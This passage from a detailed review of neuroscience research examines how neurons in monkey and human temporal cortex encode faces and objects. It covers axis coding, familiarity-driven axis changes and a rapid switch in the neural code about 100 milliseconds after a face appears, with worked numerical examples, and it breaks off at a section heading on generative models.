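"Approximately linear" still somewhat overstates the fit. The responses came from the digital twins, which have no trial-to-trial noise, so a better model could in principle explain the remaining 77 percent of the variation. An axis free to point anywhere in the feature space might explain some of it. The regression also does not show whether tuning is flat in the orthogonal directions, and a cell tuned to a bounded region between m and its neighbours could produce part of the same gradient.

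The difference between graded and sparse neurons fits the axis equation. A large constant c0 leaves room for firing to fall as well as rise. A high threshold removes the lower half of the ramp, so only similarity to the preferred picture should matter. Karantzas and colleagues found this in the sparse V4 neurons, where replacing l with a random picture made little difference.

### Recordings from human temporal cortex

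Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, looked for axis coding in 14 epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. The patients viewed 500 photographs from 50 categories, including dogs, bread and furniture, and pressed a button whenever a picture repeated. In the visual cortex, where the electrodes did not isolate single neurons, Cao and colleagues measured high-gamma power, the strength of the signal between 70 and 170 hertz. It reflects the average firing of the neurons around each contact, or channel.

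They described the photographs with features from an image-recognition network and used partial least squares regression to predict each channel's responses from those features. This method reduces many features to a few combinations (here four), chosen because they vary together with the response. For each channel, they fitted the model to half of the pictures and predicted the responses to the other half. They counted a channel as axis-coding if the model's predictions were more accurate than those from 95 percent of 1,000 runs with shuffled labels.

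In the fusiform gyrus, 41 percent of the visually responsive channels on the left and 44 percent on the right passed the test for axis coding. Together, that is 85 of 201 channels, or 31 percent of all channels when those that did not respond to pictures are included. About 5 percent would pass by chance. The two sides did not differ much, but the neighbouring inferior temporal gyrus had significantly more axis-coding channels on the left, where 25 percent passed, than on the right.

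In eight patients, the team also used models fitted to the first set of photographs to predict responses to a second set with different categories. In the fusiform gyrus, 35 percent of left and 50 percent of right channels passed this harder test. In the inferior temporal gyrus, 27 percent of left and 24 percent of right channels did, so the difference between hemispheres may not be stable.

The paper also reports that the axis model explained 63 percent of the variance in the fusiform gyrus, compared with 17 percent for a model based on object categories. The 63 percent is an average over all visually responsive channels, more than half of which had failed the prediction test, and individual channels differed little from it (a standard deviation of about 4 points). Values this high and uniform probably reflect the flexibility of the regression more than the channels' tuning, so the predictions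 for new pictures are better evidence of axis coding. Cao and colleagues did, however, obtain similar results after controlling for the number of inputs.

Even those predictions are a weaker test than the ones in monkeys and tree shrews, because Cao and colleagues did not check for flat tuning in the null space. Averaging across neurons makes the problem worse. Many axis neurons average to another axis response, whose axis is the mean of theirs, but a mixture of broadly tuned exemplar neurons can also average to something close to a ramp, so a ramp-like response in a channel could come from either.

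A channel's tuning can provide evidence about the map, because a clear axis suggests that neighbouring neurons share some of their weights. If 10,000 neighbouring neurons had equally steep axes in random directions, their mean would be only about a hundredth as long as a single neuron's axis, and the channel would show almost no tuning. In macaques, neighbours share mainly the coarsest dimensions, and the human channels are consistent with this. In the fusiform gyrus, 60 percent of the axes aligned best with a dimension running from natural to artificial objects and 28 percent with animacy. Only 12 percent aligned best with the spiky–stubby dimension, which is prominent in macaques. Cao and colleagues suspect that this share was low because their photographs had rich backgrounds, while the monkeys saw isolated objects.

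None of this shows that people encode face identity along axes. In the right fusiform gyrus, 38 percent of channels responded most to pictures of people, compared with 9 percent in the left, but gymnasts were the only people among the 50 categories, and ten photographs of them are far too few to map how neurons distinguish one face from another.

### Regions in the human medial temporal lobe

Most recordings from single human neurons come from the amygdala and hippocampus, in the medial temporal lobe, where Quiroga's team found the Jennifer Aniston cell. Some cells there respond to many different images of one person, which Cao (2025) describes as exemplar coding. The recordings from 2026 suggest slightly broader coding, in which 106 of 928 single neurons in this part of the brain responded to objects within a limited region of a two-dimensional space that Cao and colleagues built from the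 fusiform axes. A typical region contained 20 to 30 of the 500 pictures, from 10 to 15 categories.

In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) had earlier studied this kind of tuning with faces. They showed 500 photographs of 50 celebrities to a face-recognition network and called a unit identity-selective if its activity differed significantly between people. Some units were selective for one person, and many for several. The other units could not distinguish between people, even when taken together. The network's units represented facial features similarly to monkey and human neurons that had responded to the same pictures. Some units, like the human neurons, were tuned to regions of the feature space.

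Their criterion for identity selectivity doesn't distinguish region coding from axis coding, because an axis neuron with a high threshold also responds to only a few people, as the sparse AM cells did. But an axis neuron keeps firing as a picture moves further along the neuron's axis, whereas a region-coding neuron stops once the picture leaves the region.

Cao and colleagues did not design images to test this. But a thresholded axis neuron should usually still show a significant linear fit, and they cite earlier recordings from single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that found no axis coding. Their own recording channels there showed very little axis coding. This favours region coding over hidden axis coding, and it fits Chang and Tsao's proposal that areas beyond the face patches identify faces.

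## How familiar faces change the axes

The early evidence for axis coding came entirely from unfamiliar faces, so it could not show how a neuron responds to a face the animal knows. Neuroscientists have long assumed that the cortex stores long-term memories in the same areas that process the original sights and sounds. If so, neurons with preferred axes must also store memories of particular individuals.

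It is not obvious how face patches could both represent faces with an axis code and store memories of familiar ones. In an axis code, a small change in a face produces a small change in the population's response. Models of memory for separate items usually rely instead on attractors, which are stable patterns of activity that a network settles into from any similar starting pattern. An attractor for a companion's face would help a monkey recognise it in poor light, but it would also distort the monkey's view of any stranger who looked like that companion. Liang She and colleagues therefore asked whether familiarity alters the axis code.

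### Known and unknown monkeys

They recorded from AM and from two face patches beyond it, PR and TP. PR is in the perirhinal cortex, a neighbouring area important for visual memory, and TP is in the temporal pole, the front tip of the temporal lobe. Most cells in each patch were face-selective (93 percent in AM, 74 percent in PR and 88 percent in TP). The data for each patch came from two or three macaques.

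The main experiment used monkey faces, which drove the cells more strongly than human faces. She and colleagues built an active appearance model from 165 photographs of macaques and used it to generate 1,000 unfamiliar faces. They mixed these at random with 36 familiar faces. According to their supplementary methods, nine of the 36 were current or former cagemates and roommates, eight were monkeys known only from pictures, and 19 were known from film clips. The subject monkeys had seen the pictures and clips every day for at least a month. The team redrew the familiar faces with the same model so that a synthetic look would not distinguish the unfamiliar ones.

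Two behavioural tests confirmed that the monkeys knew the familiar faces. When a familiar and an unfamiliar face appeared side by side for ten seconds, the monkeys looked longer at the unfamiliar one. In a touch-screen matching task with samples at several levels of blur, they identified familiar faces more accurately than unfamiliar ones. During the recordings, however, they only had to look at a spot.

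### Two axes for one cell

Cells in AM, and many in PR and TP, had the expected ramps for unfamiliar faces. Responses to familiar faces in AM and PR did not follow these ramps. The familiar face that a cell responded to most strongly often lay near the middle of its ramp.

To measure this across the population, She and colleagues computed each cell's preferred axis from 964 of the unfamiliar faces. They compared it with an axis computed from the 36 familiar faces and another computed from the remaining 36 unfamiliar faces. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for axes that point the same way and 0 for axes at right angles.

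The left-out strangers are essential to this comparison because 36 faces give only a rough estimate of an axis. She and colleagues used 20 features. If these vary equally and the axis accounts for half the variation in a cell's responses, an estimate from 36 faces will typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.7 with the true axis. A low similarity for familiar faces would therefore mean little by itself. But the similarity was significantly lower for familiar faces than for the left-out strangers in AM (134 cells) and PR (72 cells). It was not significantly lower in TP (197 cells), at least when the team averaged over the whole response.

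The axes for familiar and unfamiliar faces were similar at first and separated later. These are the times, in milliseconds after the picture appeared, at which each effect became significant in the main experiment:

| | AM | PR | TP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to faces | 95 | 105 | 90 |
| Familiar and unfamiliar faces distinguishable | 95 | 105 | 135 |
| Difference in average firing | 125 | 135 | 105 |
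| Difference in preferred axes | 105 | 175 | 255 |

(The article also gives 155 milliseconds for the axes in PR.) The change is distinct from the faster one that occurs at about 100 milliseconds for both familiar and unfamiliar faces.

Late in the response, cells still seem to encode familiar faces along an axis, but a different one from the axis for unfamiliar faces. With equal numbers of faces, the familiar axes explained responses to familiar faces as well as the unfamiliar axes explained responses to unfamiliar faces. That alone would be weak evidence, because a regression with 20 features explains more than half the variance of pure noise across 36 faces. But the axes also diverged among the cells whose tuning to both kinds of face was stronger than in shuffled data.

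Mismatched features could have produced a false difference between the axes for familiar and unfamiliar faces. The familiar faces belonged to real monkeys, while the model drew each feature of an unfamiliar face independently, and an uneven spread of features tilts a spike-triggered average. She and colleagues selected 30 familiar and 30 unfamiliar faces with closely matched features, and the axes still differed in AM and PR. They also repeated the analysis with a formula that corrects for correlated features. For some recordings in PR and TP, they used another set of unfamiliar faces, made by shuffling the feature values of the 36 familiar faces.

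### Why a weaker response cannot explain the change

In AM and PR, familiarity changed the order of a cell's responses to faces, from strongest to weakest. Repetition suppression, the drop in these neurons' firing to things seen often, cannot turn a cell's axis because it preserves this order, though many researchers had taken it to be the neural mark of a memory. If a cell's responses to familiar faces all fall by a third, the face that evoked the strongest response still does, and the same is true of any transformation that preserves the order of the responses.

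She and colleagues checked this by replacing the 36 familiar faces with 36 low-contrast ones, which should weaken responses without reordering them. The axes for low-contrast and normal faces did not differ significantly. The team also could not explain the axis change for familiar faces by reduced sensitivity to some features or by a change in the curve g.

The weaker response to familiar faces also depended on the mix of faces shown. In a first experiment, familiar faces outnumbered unfamiliar ones by about two to one, and cells in all three patches fired less to the familiar faces. In the main experiment, unfamiliar faces outnumbered familiar ones by about 28 to one, and the familiar faces evoked the stronger response, even when the pictures were the same. Unexpected pictures tend to evoke more firing, so the average response may reflect surprise more than memory. The axis change was present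 in both experiments.

In humans, too, familiarity does not always reduce the response to a face. *Theta synchronization coordinates ventral temporal and medial temporal coding of human face familiarity* reports recordings from 13 patients in which only 37 of 663 channels distinguished familiar from unfamiliar faces. About three quarters of those 37 responded more strongly to familiar faces.

Recordings that followed single neurons for weeks are harder to reconcile with an axis change. Koyano, Esch and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive neuronal plasticity in primate visual cortex during stimulus familiarization*, used fine implanted wires to track 139 neurons in AM while new pictures became familiar. The early response hardly changed. The late response, from 200 to 500 milliseconds, faded with a typical time constant of about four days, and showing a picture 40 times a day instead of ten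 had little effect on how fast it faded. Strong responses tended to fade most, and the neurons' selectivity stayed roughly the same. This seems like the order-preserving change that She and colleagues rule out.

The two findings may still be compatible. Koyano and colleagues measured selectivity over a mixture of human faces, monkey faces and whole monkeys, so selectivity could stay much the same even if the order of a neuron's responses to the monkey faces changed. Responses also clearly faded for only about a sixth of neuron-picture pairs, and a loss that affects only some faces will reorder them. However, Koyano and colleagues followed the same pictures as they became familiar, whereas She and colleagues compared two different sets of faces. Tracking a cell's axis while an animal gets to know a set of faces would show whether the findings are compatible.

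### The dispute over the temporal pole

TP seemed the patch most likely to have a special code for known faces. In *A fast link between face perception and memory in the temporal pole*, Landi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2021) had recorded 98 cells there, which responded more than three times as strongly to personally familiar monkeys as to unfamiliar ones. One cell responded to only one of 145 faces, that of a monkey the animal knew. AM showed no effect of familiarity. Landi and colleagues concluded that TP links the sight of a face to memory of the individual.

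Liang She and colleagues found the reverse in their first experiment, where TP responded more to strangers. They point out that the "unfamiliar" monkeys in the earlier study by Landi and colleagues were familiar as pictures, since the animals had seen every image thousands of times. Landi and colleagues regard this as a strength, because mere exposure cannot explain why TP responded more to monkeys the animals had lived with. Both results could hold if TP responds most to new faces, less to personal acquaintances and least to faces known only from pictures.

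That would not remove every disagreement. Landi and colleagues could decode identity from TP only for familiar monkeys, while She and colleagues found ramps there for strangers. Part of the reason may be that a set of 1,000 faces can reveal tuning too weak to detect with 72. She and colleagues also found that TP responded more strongly to faces of other species than to human or monkey faces, which is odd for an area specialised for familiar individuals.

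### A shift, then a rotation

In AM, a decoder could tell familiar faces from unfamiliar ones almost as soon as the cells responded, when the axes for the two were still alike. Liang She and colleagues explain that the early responses to familiar faces have the same layout in neural space as those to unfamiliar faces, but are shifted in a direction unrelated to any facial feature. Some neurons fire slightly more to familiar faces and others slightly less. Later, the layout for familiar faces also becomes distorted, which appears in single cells as a change of axis.

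Two hypothetical neurons, J and K, can illustrate this. For strangers, both fire at 20 + 4 × width, so a decoder can recover the width of a face as (J + K − 40)/8. Familiarity lowers J by 3 and raises K by 3. Late in the response to a familiar face, both axes also turn by about 37 degrees, and 4 × width becomes 3.2 × width + 2.4 × eye distance. Take a face with a width of 1 and an eye distance of −1:

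| | J | K | Decoded width | K − J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, early or late | 24 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Familiar, early | 21 | 27 | 1 | 6 |
| Familiar, late | 17.8 | 23.8 | 0.2 | 6 |

The shift doesn't change the decoded width because its effects on J and K cancel. It also doesn't change their average firing, but the difference K − J shows that the face is familiar. After the rotation, the same decoder estimates a nearly average width for a wide face.

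In the recordings, the direction that distinguished familiar from unfamiliar faces was nearly orthogonal to the directions for 20 facial features, both early and late. In PR, familiarity could be decoded 30 milliseconds before average firing differed. That gap is less certain than it looks, because the analysis of the shift used a 50-millisecond window, which may include later spikes.

She and colleagues tested how this affects decoding. They fitted a linear decoder to responses to 999 strangers' faces and applied it to the remaining stranger and to the familiar faces. With early responses, it recovered the features of familiar faces well and produced good reconstructions. With late responses, it did poorly on familiar faces even though they had fitted it to late responses to strangers, so the failure came from familiarity and not simply from using a decoder at the wrong time.

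A brain area that reads AM with one fixed set of weights would therefore misjudge the features of a friend's face from about a tenth of a second after the face appears. It could avoid this by relying on the earlier part of the response or by using different weights for familiar faces. The second option is feasible because the familiarity signal arrives before the axes have moved far. No recording has yet shown which method the brain uses, if either.

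### Where the late signal comes from

She and colleagues tested whether the change in AM comes from PR, which sends strong feedback to AM and has a long-established role in visual memory. They silenced PR with muscimol in one monkey and recorded 85 cells in AM before and after. The drug raised the responses of some cells and lowered those of others, but it affected responses to familiar and unfamiliar faces alike, and the axes still diverged late in the response. It also did not affect decoding of familiarity or facial features from AM.

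This makes PR an unlikely source. She and colleagues also suggest that the mechanism is intrinsic to IT cortex, which is plausible but less certain, because AM could also receive memory signals from areas they did not silence. Results from ML, which feeds AM, give their view some support. Axes also diverged there, and familiarity was readable even sooner. The memory may lie in connections throughout the face patch system, rather than being added by a single area at the end.

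### What a second code could be for

Liang She and colleagues speculate that the late code allows a network to store familiar faces as attractors. If familiar faces move into a part of the activity space that unfamiliar faces do not occupy, the network could pull a noisy view of a familiar face towards the stored one without distorting other faces.

Small nonlinear distortions of the axis code can also let a network store more faces. With a pure axis code, capacity grows with the number of dimensions of the face space, perhaps 50, because patterns that vary along only a few dimensions resemble one another and the stored memories interfere. The distortions make the patterns more distinct, so capacity can grow with the number of neurons, which is far larger.

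Boyle, Posani and colleagues (2024), in *Tuned geometries of hippocampal representations meet the computational demands of social memory*, found something similar in mice. They imaged neurons in CA2, a part of the hippocampus, while a mouse explored two others, then swapped the positions of those two. When the two were strangers, the neurons represented identity and position almost independently, in a low-dimensional arrangement. When they were littermates, the arrangement had more dimensions, and familiarity appeared as a separate shift. Mice with a larger increase in dimensions did better on a test of recognising whether another mouse was new.

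The parallel is inexact because rotating the axes would not provide the extra capacity the theory requires. If every neuron's axis turns but keeps its length, the code has as many dimensions as before, and familiar faces lie no farther apart on average. The extra capacity would have to come from nonlinear distortions, which should make a straight axis fit familiar faces less well than unfamiliar ones. She and colleagues found that it fitted both equally well, although with 36 faces they could easily have missed a small difference. They did find that distances between population responses differed for familiar and unfamiliar faces, but they caution that these distances, and decoding accuracy, may reflect how much a picture stands out at the time rather than how well the monkey remembers it.

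## A change of code within a single response

Chang and Tsao computed each neuron's preferred axis from a single spike count per face, taken between 50 and 300 milliseconds after the face appeared. Later researchers divided the response into shorter windows and found that a neuron's tuning changes partway through. This change might resolve the conflict between axis coding and norm-based coding. An axis computed from a long window may also blend two quite different axes.

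### Late suppression of the average face

In 2006, Leopold and colleagues showed monkeys faces that changed in steps from the average face to a particular person, and then to a caricature of that person. Neurons in the anterior inferotemporal cortex tended to fire least to the average face and more as a face moved away from it. Giese and Leopold (2005) had compared recordings from the inferotemporal cortex with a norm-based model and an exemplar-based model, but not with an axis-coding model. The norm-based model fitted better than the exemplar-based one.

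The conflict with the ramps that Chang and Tsao found might simply mean that the two groups had recorded from different kinds of cell.

*Dynamic Suppression of Average Facial Structure Shapes Neural Tuning in Three Macaque Face Patches* (Koyano, Jones and colleagues, 2021) made that explanation less likely by showing norm-based tuning in AM and ML as well as AF. The study used realistic morphed faces at different distances from the average, in a face space based on human perception. The neurons first responded with a burst of firing, and their tuning around the average emerged only afterwards, as firing to faces near the average fell while firing to distinctive faces continued. Spikes across the population became more synchronised at the same time, which suggests that inhibitory neurons were suppressing the response. Control experiments ruled out short-term adaptation as the cause.

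If a neuron has one kind of tuning early and another kind later, a single spike count will mix the two. Suppose that its firing follows a ramp in the first half of the response and a V in the second half, as a face moves along the neuron's preferred axis through the average at 0:

| Position on the axis | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early firing rate | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
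| Late firing rate | 18 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Average of the two | 15 | 15 | 15 | 19 | 23 |

The average response is flat on one side and rises on the other. An axis neuron with a threshold gives the same curve, so the axis equation would fit the average perfectly, and a researcher who looked only at the average would miss the V-shaped tuning late in the response.

Averaging over time probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The ramp contributes nothing at right angles to the preferred axis, so half of the V should remain in the time-averaged response there. Yet firing hardly varied across a series of Chang and Tsao's engineered faces that ran in such a direction and passed close to the average face. The neurons they tested this way may have had little norm-based tuning, or the tuning may have had too little time to develop. Koyano and colleagues found the suppression in the sustained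 part of the response, and Chang and Tsao showed each face for only 150 milliseconds.

### Separate axes for faces and objects

The clearest evidence that the axis itself changes comes from *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, by Yuelin Shi, Doris Tsao and colleagues. According to Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?*, the project began with the question of whether a model fitted only to objects could predict a face cell's responses to faces.

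The work on object space suggested that face cells use a general code for objects. The opposing view is that the brain has special machinery for faces. In one version, a gate first detects whether a picture shows a face, and the brain analyzes the face in detail only if it passes the gate. This would help explain why people discriminate the parts of a face best when they see them in a whole, upright face.

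Shi and colleagues recorded from ML and AM in three macaques with Neuropixels probes, thin electrodes 45 millimetres long that can record from 384 of their 4,416 contacts at a time. In the main recordings, the monkeys saw 1,525 photographs of human faces and 1,392 pictures of objects for 150 milliseconds each. Most pictures appeared about ten times, but the 100 faces and 100 objects that the team set aside for testing appeared about 30 times each.

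The features were 60 principal components of AlexNet's fc6 layer. For each cell, the team fitted one axis to the responses to objects and another to the responses to faces. Their regression formula corrects for features that vary unequally or together, which Chang and Tsao's spike-triggered average did not. They analysed only cells that preferred faces and for which an axis could predict responses to new faces and new objects at least slightly better than the cell's average response did. In the main ML recording, 151 of 563 units met these conditions, and the proportions in the other three samples were similar. The results therefore describe roughly a quarter of the recorded units, which the team selected partly because a linear axis could predict their responses.

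Over a window from 50 to 220 milliseconds, a cell's face axis and object axis were largely unrelated. In the plane of the first two components, the directions of the object axes had a standard deviation of 37 degrees, compared with 82 degrees for the face axes of the same cells. The weights of the two axes were uncorrelated on the second component (−0.07) and nearly uncorrelated on the first. An axis fitted to faces explained none of the variance in responses to objects, and vice versa. In one cell, the object axis explained 62 percent of the variance for objects and the face axis explained 54 percent for faces, yet the two axes pointed in opposite directions.

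Faces occupy a small region of object space, so an axis fitted to objects might fail to predict responses to faces only because it has to extrapolate. Shi and colleagues checked this with the 126 most face-selective units in the fc6 layer of AlexNet. These units have a single axis in object space by construction, and fitting it involves the same kind of extrapolation error. Their face and object axes were correlated, so extrapolation does not account for the difference between the two axes in the monkeys' neurons. That difference also remained when faces and objects appeared in random order instead of separate blocks, and when the team used only objects whose features followed a bell curve.

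### The axis for faces reverses at about 100 milliseconds

Shi and colleagues then refitted the axes in 20-millisecond windows moving through the response. In ML, the object axis settled by 60 milliseconds and stayed the same while the picture was on the screen. The face axis was aligned with it from 50 to 100 milliseconds. Firing to faces peaked at 93 milliseconds. After 100 milliseconds, the correlation between the two axes became negative, and by 118 milliseconds the face axis had settled in its new direction.

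The face axis often reversed direction in the plane of the first two components. Before the change, a typical cell fired most to the faces farthest from ordinary objects, and afterwards it fired least to them. The reversal was clear in 62 percent of cells in ML and 57 percent in AM, where it came later. The near-zero correlation over the longer window was therefore misleading, because agreement early in the response and opposition later had partly cancelled out.

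The switch took less than 20 milliseconds and happened at about the same time across the population. According to Caltech's announcement, the switch finishes within 20 milliseconds of the monkey seeing a face, but the cells do not respond that early. The switch is also much larger than a delay in some features would produce. If information about the eyes simply arrived after information about the outline of the head, a cell would gain weights on the eyes, but its existing weights would not change sign.

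Estimating an axis takes hundreds of pictures, but a reversal should also be visible in the response to a single picture. The cells that fire most at first should later fire least, and vice versa. Shi and colleagues tested this by correlating the pattern of firing across cells at 60 to 80 milliseconds with the pattern at 100 to 120 milliseconds. Human and monkey faces reliably produced a reversal. Dog faces did so less consistently, and objects that happen to look like faces produced weaker effects.

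They describe this measure as free of human-defined categories because it uses neural responses to determine whether a patch processes a picture as a face. That description is slightly generous, since they trained a classifier on labelled faces and objects to convert the correlations into a score. But the correlations don't depend on the classifier or the choice of feature space.

Many neurons recorded elsewhere in the inferotemporal cortex also changed their axes in response to the kind of picture they preferred, although usually less strongly and less consistently than in face patches. Face patches may just be where a shared process is easiest to see.

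### Simpler explanations

Strong firing alone does not seem to reverse a cell's axis. If it did, the axis could appear to change without any change in the information about the face that the cell receives. Shi and colleagues compared the 100 most effective objects with the 100 least effective faces. The objects evoked 29 percent more firing, but only the faces changed the axis. Faces partly covered, mixed with noise or reduced to stark black-and-white patches also triggered the change, even when they evoked fairly weak responses.

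Differences in response timing could also produce a false reversal. If a cell responds later to less preferred faces, its response to them may still be strong when its response to preferred faces has already faded, which would briefly reverse the ranking. In that case, the reversal should disappear when the analysis includes only the half of the faces that drove the cell best early on. But the early and late axes were negatively correlated for those faces too.

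Adaptation might raise a cell's threshold after the first burst. When the team raised the threshold of simulated axis neurons, the neurons' axes hardly changed, as expected if a threshold alters only the function g. The team also ruled out differences in fine and coarse detail between the face and object pictures as an explanation.

This leaves an interaction between neurons as the likely cause, but it is harder to say where those neurons are. Shi and colleagues argue that the connections are within the patch, because AM switches after ML and so cannot be sending the signal that makes ML switch. This rules out AM, but not every other area that might send feedback to ML. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), Tsao says that initial findings favour local circuits but that the team doesn't have "clinching evidence".

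### How inhibition could reverse an axis

One plausible local mechanism is lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours. In a simple hypothetical patch, every cell fires 4 more spikes per second for each unit of roundness in a face. Half of the cells also fire 4 more for each unit of eye distance, and the other half fire 4 fewer. A moment after the first response, each cell receives its original input minus 1.75 times the average change in firing across the patch.

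A face with a roundness of 1 raises every cell's response by 4, so the average change is also 4. Each cell's next response is 4 − 1.75 × 4 = −3, which reverses its tuning to roundness. For eye distance, the increases and decreases average to zero, so the inhibition is also zero and the cells keep their tuning. The inhibition therefore reverses only the tuning that the cells share. It has to be strong, because a factor below 1 would only weaken the shared tuning.

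Shi and colleagues built a model with 100 connected units. They gave it the same randomly chosen gradient of input at two successive steps and trained it to produce the opposite gradient at the second step. The model learned a simple form of lateral inhibition. Because it was trained to reverse its input, this shows that lateral inhibition can produce the reversal, but it isn't independent evidence that the brain does it this way. Koyano and colleagues inferred inhibition from synchronised spikes in the same patches, which makes the idea more credible.

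Neither the model nor the example above explains why objects do not change the axis. Some pictures of faceless animal bodies drove the cells more strongly than some faces did, so they should have triggered the inhibition if it depended only on the total activity in the patch. Something must switch the inhibition on for faces in particular, but the recordings do not show what. Real cells also acquire new tuning, which the example does not reproduce.

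### From detecting a face to telling faces apart

Shi and colleagues measured this new tuning in a second 60-dimensional space, computed from faces alone to emphasise the differences between people. Between the 80–100 and 120–140 millisecond windows, weights on the leading dimensions tended to change sign. On dimensions 6 to 60, cells lost tuning to some features and gained tuning to others, so the later weights could not be predicted from the earlier ones. One cell's new tuning ran from faces with close-set eyes, a sharp chin and a light complexion to faces with wide-set eyes, a round chin and a dark complexion. After 140 milliseconds, the weights were stable.

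The number of dimensions needed to account for 90 percent of the variance in the population's responses also rose, from 79 at 80–100 milliseconds to 91 at 120–140 milliseconds. This fits the emergence of new tuning, but noise may account for part of the rise. Random fluctuations differ from cell to cell, so they spread over almost as many dimensions as there are cells. If all 151 cells fired purely at random, accounting for 90 percent of the variance would take well over 100 dimensions. Noise could make up a larger share of the variance in the later window because firing is past its peak by then.

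The researchers tested this more directly by reconstructing faces from the responses of 332 cells in ML and 154 in AM. A linear decoder predicted the features of each face, and a generative network turned the features into a picture. The team fitted separate decoders to an early part of the response (50–100 milliseconds in ML), a late part (120–170) and a combination of the two with the same total duration. Reconstructions from the late and combined responses were reasonable likenesses, and those from the early responses were less accurate.

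When Shi and colleagues fitted a decoder to early responses and applied it to late ones, or the other way round, reconstruction failed completely. A reversed axis impairs decoding more than noise would. Suppose a cell fires at 20 + 4 × roundness spikes per second early in the response and 20 − 3 × roundness late. A decoder fitted to the early response calculates roundness as (rate − 20)/4. If a face has a roundness of 2, the cell's late response is 14 spikes per second, which the decoder converts to a roundness of −1.5. The decoder therefore reconstructs a round face as long and narrow, and better recordings would only make this error more consistent.

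These results led Shi and colleagues to conclude that face cells first detect a face and then discriminate between faces. Early in the response, all the cells measure roughly the same thing, which is how much a picture differs from an ordinary object in the direction of a face. This measure is useful for detection but does little to identify whose face it is, because every face scores highly. The later reversal in effect subtracts what faces have in common, which lets the cells signal smaller differences. Shi suggests in The Transmitter that lowering the high initial firing rate also saves energy and bandwidth. The late response is sparser, as expected after such a subtraction.

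Faces near the average differ least from what all faces share, so the same process might also produce the late suppression that Koyano and colleagues observed. The match is imperfect because a reversed ramp falls from one end of the axis to the other, while norm-based tuning rises on both sides of the average.

With few cells, the early responses gave the most accurate reconstructions, and the late ones overtook them only as the number of cells grew. This result is compatible with the idea that the late code is better for discrimination. In a simple example, ten independent features describe a face. The first has a variance of 9 and the other nine have a variance of 1 each, for a total of 18. Every early cell measures the first feature, and each late cell measures a different one. Without noise, one early cell captures half the total variance and further early cells add nothing, while ten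 late cells capture all of it.

| Number of cells | Variance captured early | Variance captured late, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 100% |

The features that distinguish faces from objects are also among those that vary most between faces, so a handful of early cells can already tell faces apart fairly well. Additional early cells mostly measure the same features. Shi and colleagues found the same crossover when they simulated early cells tuned to 5 dimensions and late cells tuned to 60.

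Their "identification" score for these comparisons only ranks the three windows (early, late and combined) against each other. For each face, they compared the reconstructions from the three windows with the best picture the generative network could make of that face, and counted the closest one as correct. Unlike Chang and Tsao's 75 percent, the score doesn't measure the chance of picking the right person from among many faces.

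Two other analyses support their conclusion without relying on reconstructions. The population's responses to different faces grew further apart, relative to the overall variability, after the distinction between faces and objects had peaked. The team also made synthetic faces that had the same values on the ten leading features of shape and appearance and differed only in the rest. Discrimination between these faces still improved late in the response, so the improvement doesn't come only from the reversal in the leading dimensions.

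A conference abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Face and Body Perception* describes a similar sequence in ML and AL. Information about a picture's level of blur emerged first, and information about identity emerged later, with a longer delay for blurrier pictures.

The monkeys in Shi and colleagues' study only looked at a spot, so what they perceived is unknown. Johannes Fahrenfort, a psychologist who was not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that the switch could also reflect "a change in perceptual organization or in conscious experience". Shi replied that such descriptions might apply to the same event at different levels. The team plans to train monkeys to report when they see a face in an ambiguous picture, and Tsao predicts that the code will switch when, and only when, they report one.

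### What a long counting window measures

Tsao has drawn a strong conclusion from these results, telling Caltech that "the idea that cells have these static tuning functions is simply not true". Her 2017 findings nevertheless survive better than this might suggest, because adding up two linear responses gives another linear response. Take a cell that measures only roundness at first and later reverses that tuning while gaining a weight on eye distance:

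early rate = 20 + 4 × roundness

late rate = 20 − 3 × roundness + 4 × eye distance

If the two phases last equally long, the average rate is

20 + 0.5 × roundness + 2 × eye distance

Counting spikes over the whole response will show a firing rate that ramps along one axis and stays flat at right angles to it, as Chang and Tsao found, but the cell is not tuned to that axis at any moment of the response. The measured axis lies about 76 degrees from the early axis and 51 degrees from the late one, and the tuning along it is only about half as steep as along either.

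The null space is also a product of the long window. These three faces all lie in the null space of the average response, so they count as metamers for this cell:

| Face | Roundness | Eye distance | Early rate | Late rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average face | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Round, with eyes slightly close together | 2 | −0.5 | 28 | 12 | 20 |
| Long, with eyes slightly far apart | −1 | 0.25 | 16 | 24 | 20 |

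All three faces evoke the same total number of spikes, but the timing of the spikes would distinguish the faces. Chang and Tsao's engineered faces were metamers in this weaker sense, because the responses they evoked were equal in spike count. A neuron that adds up its inputs over a quarter of a second could not distinguish such faces, but one that responds to the last 20 milliseconds of input could.

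How much each phase affects the 2017 axes depends on how many spikes it contributes. In ML, the period after the switch is about four fifths of the 50–300 millisecond window, so the ML axes probably resemble the late axes more than the early ones. However, the high firing rate before 100 milliseconds gives the early phase more influence than its length suggests. The problem is smaller for objects, because a face cell's axis for objects does not change.

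The 2017 reconstructions don't depend on a constant axis either. Chang and Tsao fitted and tested their decoder on total spike counts, so it worked with whatever mixture of the early and late codes those counts contained. Shi and colleagues gave their decoder separate weights for the early and late responses in their combined window, which allowed it to use both codes.

The strict version of the axis model fits these results less well. Its original equation gives each neuron one list of weights, c, for every stimulus, but in face patches the weights have to depend on whether the picture shows a face and how long ago it appeared. This is separate from the effect of familiarity. Within a short window, a weighted sum of features still predicts part of a cell's response to new faces. It is less certain that the cell's tuning is also flat at right angles to its axis in that window, because Shi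 and colleagues did not repeat the test with faces engineered for each cell.

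## Single neurons matched to single units of a generative model

The flat tuning and the reconstructions do not show whether a neuron's preferred axis corresponds to one meaningful feature. To test for this axis alignment directly, Higgins and colleagues trained networks to compress and redraw face photographs, without using neural data, and then checked whether single neurons in AM respond like single units of those networks.

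If they do, a neuron tuned to about six dimensions of the active appearance model (the average in the 2017 experiment) might be tuned to just one feature in a better set of coordinates.

### What a β-VAE learns to do

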